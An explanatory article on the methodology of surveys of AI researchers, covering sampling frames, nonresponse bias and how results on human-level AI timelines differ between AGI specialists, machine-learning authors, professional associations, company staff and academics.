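# Nonresponse, Sampling Frames and Representativeness in Surveys of AI Researchers

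## What it means for a survey of AI researchers to be representative

A survey of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers is representative if its results are close to what they would have been if every researcher of interest had answered the same questions. These surveys are most often run to learn when researchers expect machines to match human abilities and what they think will follow. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its invitation lists come from a few publication venues, and most of the people invited do not reply.

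The central ESPAI question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimate how many years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Based on the 2023 answers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) estimates a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate. An older survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median 50% chance around 2040–2050, but it used a less demanding definition of HLMI, a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Other surveys don't ask for dates. The UCL Centre for Responsible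 Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them most.

Journalists and scholars tend to quote survey results as the opinion of the field. VentureBeat's headline on the 2023 result gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of those questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but its headline attributes the respondents' views to "AI researchers". Even a critical article, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, calls ESPAI a poll of the field. Survey researchers also do this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues,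 2017) describes a "large, representative sample of AI experts" after inviting authors from two machine-learning conferences, and later acknowledges that such authors may not represent AI as a whole.

Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but warn that they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. So a perfectly representative survey could accurately report what researchers think and still be wrong about when HLMI arrives. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the survey disproves a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That argument hardly needs a representative sample, since a few hundred worried researchers are enough to refute "nobody", whatever led them to respond. A representative sample is needed for claims about the typical researcher or about half of all researchers.

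### From the population to the published number

Suppose a survey is meant to describe all active AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. That group is the target population. It includes Lena, an imaginary researcher who builds language models at a company and had a paper at a large machine-learning conference in 2022. The date is part of the definition because opinions change, as they did between the 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI, which were only about a year apart.

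Nobody has a register of all AI researchers, so survey organisers invite people from a substitute list, called the sampling frame. For the 2023 ESPAI, the frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (five conferences and a journal). It leaves out an AI researcher who published nothing that year, but includes a biologist who contributed data to a paper at one of the conferences, although she may not consider herself an AI researcher. Both kinds of mismatch cause coverage error, which remains even if everyone on the list answers.

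The organisers may then invite everyone on the list or a random sample. AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors in 2022 and everyone it could reach in 2023. Random sampling introduces sampling error, the chance variation in who is picked, which shrinks as the sample grows. Published confidence intervals usually measure little besides this error. Grace and colleagues note that their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, and that the predictions themselves had not converged. We can't infer anything about the people who never replied from a narrow interval around the respondents' average.

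AI Impacts then looked for email addresses for the people on its 2023 list and found them for 92%. If Lena's address had been missing or out of date, she would have dropped out without making any decision. If the email arrives and she ignores it, the survey still lacks her answers. Survey methodologists call it unit nonresponse when an invited person does not take the survey at all. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) says that people decide whether to take part by weighing rewards against drawbacks, and that interest in the topic, attitudes to surveys and chance also affect the decision. If Lena's reasons are connected with her opinions, for example because she thinks talk of HLMI is silly or urgent, this is called self-selection.

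The response rate is the share of eligible invited people who answered. The American Association for Public Opinion Research lists six formulas for it, which the National Research Council reprints. The strictest counts only complete questionnaires and keeps everyone of unknown eligibility in the denominator. The most generous also counts partial questionnaires and assumes that none of those people was eligible. Two related measures separate the reasons for nonresponse. The contact rate is the share of people whom the organisers reached, and the cooperation rate is the share of those reached who took part.

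Someone who starts the survey may skip a question or leave before reaching it, which is item nonresponse. In ESPAI, this is easy to confuse with the design of the questionnaire, which shows most questions to only a random subset of respondents. Only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave HLMI forecasts in 2023, but AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Assigning questions at random does not bias the results, but they might be biased if people choose not to answer a question they see.

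A researcher's answer also depends on how the question is asked, which is a form of measurement error. In the 2023 survey, respondents who estimated years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while those who estimated probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two formats, so differences between the people in each group cannot plausibly explain a gap that size.

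Finally, analysts have to turn the answers into a curve, which can introduce processing error. Some respondents typed "2033" instead of a number of years, and the analysts subtracted 2023. Others wrote "never", which the analysts coded as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregating the distributions both require judgement calls.

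### The size of nonresponse bias

Nonresponse bias is the error in a result that arises because those who answered differ from those who did not on the matter asked about. For an average, its size follows from simple algebra. The mean of everybody on the list is a blend of two means, each weighted by its group's share:

full mean = response rate × respondent mean + (1 − response rate) × non-respondent mean

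The survey reports the respondent mean. Subtracting the full mean from it leaves

**bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondent mean − non-respondent mean)**

In a hypothetical frame of 1,000 researchers, half expect HLMI in 20 years and half in 40, so the mean forecast is 30 years. Those with the shorter forecast find the subject more interesting, and 30% of them respond, compared with 10% of the others. The survey therefore gets 150 responses from the first group and 50 from the second, which is a response rate of 20%, and the respondents' mean forecast is 25 years. The 800 nonrespondents have a mean of 31.25 years. The nonresponse bias is the nonresponse rate times the difference between the two means, or 0.8 × (25 − 31.25) = −5, so the survey's mean forecast is five years shorter than the frame's.

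The organisers know only one of the formula's two factors. A response rate of 20% sets the multiplier at 0.8 but does not determine the gap between respondents and nonrespondents.

A different form of the same quantity looks at each person's chance of responding, which methodologists call the response propensity. Someone with a 30% chance of answering contributes, on average, 0.3 of an answer to the result. The respondent mean is therefore roughly an average in which each forecast counts in proportion to that person's propensity, and subtracting the full mean from it gives

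**bias = covariance between propensity and answer ÷ average propensity**

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. In the example, the average product is (0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 40) ÷ 2 = 5, and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The covariance is therefore −1, and dividing it by 0.2 gives −5 years again.

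The table shows what happens when the organisers raise the response rate. The 1,000 researchers are the same as before, and only how likely each half is to answer changes.

| Chance of answering, 20-year half | Chance of answering, 40-year half | Response rate | Respondent mean (years) | Bias (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 25 | −5 |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 25 | −5 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 27.5 | −2.5 |
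| 50% | 10% | 30% | 23.3 | −6.7 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 30 | 0 |

Doubling everyone's chance of answering doubles the response rate but doesn't change the bias, while adding 20 percentage points to both groups' chances halves it. Reminders that work only on people who were already likely to answer raise the response rate and make the bias worse. Even a survey with a 5% response rate has no nonresponse bias if willingness to answer is unrelated to the forecast. But a low response rate allows more bias, because people can differ more in how likely they are to answer. When nine in ten people answer, those chances cannot differ much, whereas when one in seven answers, one group can easily be several times as likely to reply as another.

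Both formulas describe means, but the ESPAI headline is not a mean of years, which could not be calculated if even one respondent answered "never". Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probabilities for each future year and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. The formulas still work when applied to these probabilities. The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. Suppose the non-respondents would have given HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 40%, where the respondents gave it 50%. The bias is then 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points. The published curve climbs from 10% to 50% between 2027 and 2047, about two points a year, so the date for the whole list would be at least four years later, and more if the curve flattens after 2047. The ten-point gap is hypothetical, but it suggests that a fairly large difference of opinion would move the date by less than the 17-year difference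 between the two ways of asking the question.

### What a response rate indicates

The covariance between the likelihood of responding and the answer can differ by question, so one survey can be badly biased on one answer and sound on another. Researchers who worry about AI risk might be more likely to take part but hold typical views on how soon a machine will fold laundry. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva, compared 959 estimates from 59 studies in which investigators could learn about non-respondents, such as through administrative records or a later follow-up. The nonresponse rate was a weak predictor of the size of the bias, which often differed widely between estimates from the same survey.

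By then, specialists were coming to accept this view. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), a note by a large group of methodologists, calls nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error and says that the profession and the public had nonetheless learned to treat response rates as a mark of quality.

The habit has become awkward as fewer people answer surveys of any kind. Allin, in *Getting the Full Picture*, a Royal Statistical Society post, describes a decline that the Covid-19 pandemic accelerated, particularly in the UK, and treats it as a threat to representativeness. In June 2025 Survey Futures, a publicly funded British collaboration on survey methods, issued a position statement by seven specialists. They hold that response rates are an unreliable indicator of nonresponse bias and an even less reliable guide to overall quality. They would still compare rates, because a survey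 that does much worse than its previous edition or similar surveys may have had problems in the fieldwork. They also want organisers to keep trying for a high response rate, but to aim for similar rates across subgroups as well. In the table above, for example, the row in which the two halves answer at 50% and 30% has half the bias of the row at 60% and 20%, with the same overall rate.

The board of the European Survey Research Association replied in March 2026. ESRA (2026) supports the statement but adds that, all else being equal, a higher response rate means less bias on average, and it prints the formula that includes the response rate to show this. It calls response rates "neither sufficient nor irrelevant". The board also treats nonresponse as one of several errors along Lena's path, from coverage to processing, so no response rate could summarise a survey's quality.

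The two bodies disagree less than they appear to. ESRA's point is correct as algebra, but it depends on "all else being equal", and the people whom an extra reminder brings in also change the gap between respondents and non-respondents. In the table's second row, that change cancels the whole benefit of the higher rate. A low response rate in a survey of AI researchers is a good reason to ask for evidence about the people who did not answer, but not to throw the result away.

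Whether such evidence exists depends partly on how the organisers recruited. Survey Futures recommends probability sampling, in which everyone on the frame has a chance of selection, because the organisers then have some information about both respondents and non-respondents. Writing to every reachable author, as ESPAI does, has the same advantage. Sharing a link on social media provides no such information about non-respondents, and no meaningful response rate can be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

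General-population pollsters can also check their results against outside data. Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* describes how the Pew Research Center compared a telephone survey with a 9% response rate to one with 22%, and compared both to government surveys and voter and consumer databases. After weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known traits of the population, Pew found few differences, with one significant exception. Surveys of AI researchers can be compared with outside records on traits such as country or seniority, but no database records when AI researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

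## Choosing between AGI specialists, machine-learning authors and the wider AI field

The organisers of a survey on human-level AI must first choose a target population, based on how closely respondents' work should relate to that subject. They could survey specialists in artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose stated goal is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They could survey the much larger group of researchers who publish papers on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Or they could survey the whole AI field, including people who work on robots, planning or logic.

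The distinction between AGI specialists and other AI researchers has shifted over time. In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom described the people who pursued general AI directly as a small minority. In 2025, Grace and colleagues listed OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that aim for human-level or transformative AI. An employee of one of these companies may be an AGI specialist by job description without ever having attended an AGI conference. The surveys that compare specialists with other researchers are older, and they define a specialist as someone who attended a conference on AGI or human-level AI. Their forecasts are out of date and are now useful mainly for measuring how far the groups differed. A panel that updates its answers, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is a better source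 of current forecasts.

### What specialists know and what they already expected

The main reason to survey specialists is that they have thought about the question. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests people with an ideological stake in the future of AI did not dominate the survey. But it also means the typical respondent was forecasting something they had seldom considered at length.

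Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for AGI specialists. All of them had done significant prior thinking about AGI, according to a passage of the paper quoted in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, and all but four were doing AI research. Their median dates for a machine passing the Turing test, in which it has to converse like a person, were 2020 (10% probability), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). Despite this prior thinking, they disagreed strongly about timing and about whether a machine would pass the Turing test before it could pass a third-grade school exam or do research worthy of a Nobel prize.

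Participants in a broader meeting three years earlier had given very different answers. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results of a live vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College whose audience included prominent AI researchers and graduate students. Of 123 voters, 41% thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

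The case against surveying AGI specialists is that they may have chosen their specialty because they already expected AGI soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast as depending on both what they know about AI and more or less unrelated traits such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI.

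To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 1,000 equally well-informed students are choosing a career. Half expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60, so their average is 40 years. If 10% of the first half and 2% of the second go into AGI research, the specialty gains 50 people with the short forecast and 10 with the long one. Their average forecast is (50 × 20 + 10 × 60) ÷ 60, or about 27 years, while the other 940 students average about 41. The specialists expect human-level AI about 14 years sooner than the others, even though both groups are equally well informed. Nearly all of the distortion falls on the smaller group, which is why AI Impacts attributes most of the bias to specialists.

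Researchers choose their specialty years before anyone sends a survey invitation, so a 100% response rate would not remove this selection effect. Whether it causes an error depends on the target population. The early dates that AGI specialists forecast are the correct result for a survey of AGI specialists. Using the same people to represent the whole AI field causes coverage error, because the sampling frame leaves out nearly everyone who chose a different specialty.

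*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, compares public predictions in the MIRI dataset, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For predictions made since 2000, the median year in which human-level AI became more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts considers the gap of about two decades between the two groups of researchers to be roughly the most that selection could account for. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain the gap instead, since specialists might expect AGI sooner because they understand it better.

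These numbers are weak evidence. They come from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others, who made their statements over at least 12 years. Somebody who spoke in 2001 had seen different technology from somebody who spoke in 2012, and two people who predict "human-level AI" may have different machines in mind. To compare groups fairly, organisers have to ask each group the same question in the same answer format, with the same definition of the milestone, at about the same date. The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities can shift a forecast by more than a decade. AI@50 and AGI-09 differed in question, definition and date.

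### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could match an ordinary person in most professions. For each probability listed, respondents chose the year by which they thought HLMI would be that likely to exist, or ticked "never".

One group consisted of participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Few of them did technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. The organisers announced the poll there, about ten days before it began. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, received the request through a mailing list. The authors also wrote to the 100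 living AI researchers with the most citations in Microsoft Academic Search, who were older and more senior than the average academic.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
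| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians that exclude anyone who ticked "never", which only seven people did for the 50% date but 28 did for the 90% date. If those 28 were counted as very late forecasts, the overall 90% median would move to the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so the reported median of 2075 is somewhat early.

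The AGI group gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance, eight to ten years before the other groups, and also the earliest for a 90% chance. The four groups' medians for a 10% chance were within four years of each other. The most-cited authors, who had no special interest in AGI, gave a median date for a 90% chance that was only five years later than the AGI group's and 23 years earlier than the Greek association's. A few individuals could have moved the median substantially in either of those last two groups, which had only 26 and 29 answers.

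The groups differed more on what would follow HLMI. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. The AGI group also assigned the highest average probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as an existential catastrophe, at 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. So the "optimism" that AI Impacts attributes to specialists is about the speed of progress and does not necessarily extend to its consequences.

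### How the pooled figure depends on who answered

The overall median of 2040 became the survey's best-known number, but nobody planned the mix of respondents behind it. The AGI group made up 20% of invitees and 42% of respondents, while the Greek association made up 46% of invitees and 15% of respondents. AGI conference participants were more than six times as likely to respond as Greek association members. Müller and Bostrom link the different response rates to familiarity, since they had organised or hosted the conferences from which two of the four groups came, and most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of them.

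Giving each group equal weight removes the effect of group size and response rate. For the 50% date, the calculation is

(2048 + 2040 + 2050 + 2050) ÷ 4 = 2047

which is seven years later than the published figure. The same calculation gives 2022 for the 10% date and 2077 for the 90% date, almost the same as the published ones.

The weights don't account for all of those seven years, because an average of group medians is a different statistic from the median of everybody's answers. The table isolates the effect of the weights by keeping the statistic fixed, both for the 50% date and for the average probability of an extremely bad outcome.

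| Weight given to each group | AGI group's share | Average of the 50% medians | Probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 42% | 2045 | 17% |
| Equal | 25% | 2047 | 14% |
| Number invited | 20% | 2048 | 12% |
| Equal, without the AGI group | 0% | 2049 | 11% |

Changing the weights moves the date by two to four years. The other five years of the difference from 2040 come from the change of statistic. The published median is the same as that of the AGI group, the earliest of the four, which can happen when many people choose the same round year. Such clustering also means that a modest change in the weights could move the pooled median from one round year to the next. Readers can calculate the exact equal-weight median from the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom put online.

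The probability of catastrophe is more sensitive. It falls from 17% to 14% with equal weights, and to 12% if each group counts according to the number invited. Averages combine exactly, so here the weights are responsible for the whole change. (The published overall figure is 18%, slightly above what the rounded group averages give.)

Equal weights are no more natural than the others. They count each respondent from the Greek professional association nearly three times as much as each AGI respondent, while weighting by the number invited gives the association almost half of the total weight. To choose properly, Müller and Bostrom would have needed a target population and each group's share of it. If the target were all AI researchers, AGI specialists would have deserved a very small weight in 2012, and the result would have been close to the two technical groups' answer of 2050. Müller and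 Bostrom were aware of the problem, and when they later pressed some of the non-respondents for answers, they skipped the AGI group because it already appeared biased.

### The same questions at two kinds of conference

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran a cleaner test, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They recruited at two mainstream conferences in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and about a month later at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included the annual AGI conference and meetings on brain-inspired and neural-symbolic systems. At each place they asked randomly selected attendees to take part and emailed a survey link to those who agreed.

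They collected 286 addresses in Stockholm and 120 in Prague, and received 119 and 45 complete questionnaires. The paper prints completion rates of 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, but these counts give 41.6% and 37.5%. If the counts are right, the specialists were slightly less likely to finish the survey, the opposite of what happened in 2012. Both rates cover only people who had already agreed and given an address, so they are not comparable with rates based on everyone invited.

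The questionnaire asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. It did not mention AGI. In some questions, a collection of narrow systems could share the work, while others required broadly capable AI, a single algorithm that can handle a wide variety of tasks. The authors fitted a regression to estimate the effect of the conference while holding job role, region and gender constant. They used the logarithm of each person's 50% forecast in years, so a coefficient of β means that attending the Prague conference multiplies the forecast by e^β, assuming natural logarithms.

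| Tasks AI can do | Median for a 50% chance, all respondents (years) | Coefficient for the human-level AI conference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow systems | 10 | −0.378 | 0.69 |
| 90%, narrow systems | 25 | −0.676 | 0.51 |
| 90%, broadly capable AI | 32.5 | −0.687 | 0.50 |
| 99%, narrow systems | 50 | −0.624 | 0.54 |
| 99%, broadly capable AI | 50 | −0.774 | 0.46 |

For the four harder milestones, the specialists expected to wait about half as long as comparable people at the mainstream conferences (p ≤ 0.002). For the easiest milestone, the gap was smaller and the evidence for it weak (p = 0.06). The published version of the study, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), reports that specialists gave a median of 15 years for a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks, compared with 25 years for the whole sample. As in 2012, the groups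 had similar forecasts for the following decade but disagreed about how soon AI would be able to do the hardest tasks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that the specialists were less uncertain, measuring uncertainty as the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates, again as a logarithm. Relative to the length of the wait they predicted, however, the specialists were about as uncertain as everyone else, so their narrower ranges are not clear evidence of expertise. Halving the time until each date also halves the gap between the dates, and the coefficients for uncertainty were close to those for the forecasts.

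Of the 157 experts in the analysis, 41 had given a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one event in the near future, which is rarely justified. In one check on forecasting skill, adjusting for these answers barely changed the gap between the conferences. Which conference a person attended was also a poor guide to their individual forecast, because the original regressions explained at most a sixth of the variation between respondents, even with every variable included.

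The 2018 survey shows that specialists expected extreme automation sooner, but it can't show whether this came from their knowledge or from expectations they already held when they entered the specialty, because both would produce the same coefficients. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to know what people expected before they entered, or wait and see whose forecasts turned out better.

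### Roboticists, AI authors and machine-learning authors

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested whether researchers outside AGI were more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. He objected that the AGI group was the largest in their survey and the most likely to reply, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 roboticists, using the same definition of HLMI. The roboticists were either fellows of a professional society or authors at a robotics conference. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists.

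The four-year difference between the medians, 2061 and 2065, means little. Respondents chose from a list of dates with no option between 2050 and 2075, and Walsh estimated both medians by interpolating between those two dates.

The gap between 2061 and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 only partly supports Walsh's suspicion. Müller and Bostrom's Greek researchers and most-cited authors did not come from AGI conferences either, and both groups gave a median of 2050 for the same definition. The AGI group therefore cannot explain the 11 years between 2050 and 2061. That difference might be due to the list of dates, the four years between the surveys, the small size of the 2013 groups, or differences in who replied.

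Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing AI on The Conversation, a news site. Their median forecast was 2039, more than two decades before the experts' and almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall figure. In AI Impacts' collection of predictions, by contrast, people outside the field gave the latest dates. Neither group represents the public. The AI Impacts group consisted of six people who had made public statements, while Walsh's readers had clicked on a story about a machine beating humans and then followed a link to a survey. Interest in AI may be associated with early forecasts among the public as well as among researchers.

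The machine-learning authors in the 2016 ESPAI gave a median date of 2057 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared this with Walsh's two medians, called the questions almost identical, and concluded that experts outside machine learning hold similar views on HLMI. But Walsh, like Müller and Bostrom, asked about most professions, while ESPAI asked about every task. Grace and colleagues say in their supplement that ESPAI's definition is more demanding and should produce later dates. The machine-learning authors still gave a slightly earlier date, so they might have given a much earlier one than Walsh's respondents if both groups had been asked about the same milestone. The date also depends on the statistic, since averaging everyone's probability curves from the same ESPAI answers gives 2061.

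The 2023 ESPAI allows a better comparison. It added authors from more general AI venues to those from two machine-learning conferences, and both groups answered the same questions in the same month. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups had similar opinions, so going beyond machine learning made little difference, at least among people who publish at large AI venues.

The table sorts the main comparisons by the conditions for a fair one.

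| Groups compared | Same question | Same definition | Same date | Result for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences and three other groups (Müller and Bostrom) | Yes | Yes | Within about six months | 2040 against 2048–2050 |
| Human-level AI and mainstream conferences (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Within about two months | About half the wait for hard milestones |
| AI authors and roboticists (Walsh) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2061 against 2065 |
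| Machine-learning and general AI venues (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| Walsh's AI authors and the most-cited authors of 2013 | Different answer options | Yes | Four years apart | 2061 against 2050 |
| Machine-learning authors of 2016 and Walsh's AI authors | Different answer options | No | About eight months apart | 2057 against 2061 |
| AGI and other AI researchers in public statements (AI Impacts) | No | No | Over at least 12 years | 2033 against 2051 |

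The year of a survey can affect its forecasts more than the group surveyed. AI Impacts lists 2059 as the 50% date in a 2019 survey of machine-learning authors, almost the same as in the 2022 ESPAI. By the next ESPAI, the date had moved 13 years earlier, a larger difference than the gap between AGI specialists and any other group in Müller and Bostrom's survey. A researcher who compared specialists surveyed in 2023 with machine-learning authors surveyed in 2022 could easily have mistaken a change over time for a difference between the groups.

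### Asking a professional association

Surveys can also reach the wider field through its professional bodies. The largest attempts involve the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose members work on many kinds of AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers honoured by the association, and 80 replied. Walsh reports that Etzioni asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the best human minds, and offered four answers. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2300, so we can't tell from the result whether the Fellows were more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

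AAAI surveyed a broader group for its presidential panel on the future of AI research, aiming to include the opinion of "the entire AAAI community" (AAAI, 2025). The association's office staff prepared and delivered the survey. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% worked in corporate research. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. The panel's introduction does not include the number of people invited, so we cannot calculate a response rate from these figures.

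The respondents may also have differed from machine-learning authors in their approach to AI. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit statements and rules. Many of the association's members have spent their careers on such methods. That background may partly explain the survey's most quoted result, that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is also a judgement about a method and doesn't give a date, so it isn't comparable with a median year for HLMI.

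Respondents could choose which of the panel's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the theme of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. The chapter on that last theme warns readers to keep the self-selection in mind. A researcher may skip the AGI questions because they find the idea misguided, or answer them for the same reason. The 76% therefore describes people who received the survey, decided to take it and, most likely, opted into the questions on AGI.

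## Choosing between company staff, academics and selected expert panels

Organisers also have to decide how much their results should depend on people who work at AI companies. Academics made up most of the AAAI survey's respondents. They dominate most other samples too, because they publish, which lets organisers find their addresses. Some company researchers publish nothing, so a survey that draws its sample from papers can't reach them.

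Company staff have information that academics lack. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) points out that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. During those months, its staff could judge progress by a model that outsiders had never used. But company staff also have a stake in the answer, since their employers raise money by promising rapid progress. Academics have interests too, including keeping a reputation for caution among the colleagues who review their papers and grants.

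### Industry and academia in the 2023 ESPAI

The largest comparison comes from the 2023 ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, and reported separate medians for industry and academia.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry median | Academic median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
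| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful than academics, but both groups gave bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. Both also gave a median of 5% when asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

Company staff answered the survey less often than academics, but their lower response rate alone can hardly have distorted these figures. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts. However many more company staff had answered, the combined median for an extremely good outcome would have stayed between 10% and 12.75%, as long as they resembled the company staff who did answer. Two groups can have the same median and still differ in their opinions, because people tend to choose round numbers. For example, both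 groups may have a median of 5% even if many more members of one answer 30%.

The paper does not break down forecasts of the date of HLMI by workplace. Its appendix plots them by region of undergraduate study, time in the field and number of citations. Grace and colleagues also looked up the workplaces and other traits of 369 randomly chosen respondents and tested whether these traits were associated with their answers about HLMI. They report that most were not, and mention gender and region as exceptions. This is weak evidence that company staff and academics expect HLMI at the same time. Only some respondents saw the HLMI question, and the comparison by citations, for example, covers just 229 people. If a quarter of them worked in industry, a test on that sample would have compared fewer than 60 company staff with about 170 others and could easily have missed a difference of several years.

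"Industry" is a very broad category. It groups people who build language models with people who improve product recommendations for online shops. Only a small share of industry employees have access to the most advanced unreleased models, and a survey that doesn't separate those employees from the rest can't show whether their views are unusual.

### Interviews with researchers at the leading companies

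In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could automate AI research. They were especially interested in an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs successively better AI until the process no longer needs people. The 2023 ESPAI had asked whether an argument of this kind was broadly correct. The median respondent gave it about an even chance, but the published results don't separate company staff from academics.

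The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants, whom the interviewers had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at companies that develop the most advanced language models, which the paper calls frontier companies, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

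The frontier-company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to systems that do AI research, through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided. Several thought major obstacles remained, and as a group they were more sceptical of explosive growth. All seven company researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed the subject at work, while academics had often given it little thought.

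Participants suggested several reasons for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember earlier arguments that progress would stall and have seen them proved wrong. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that an academic who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The sceptics said that companies exaggerate because they answer to investors.

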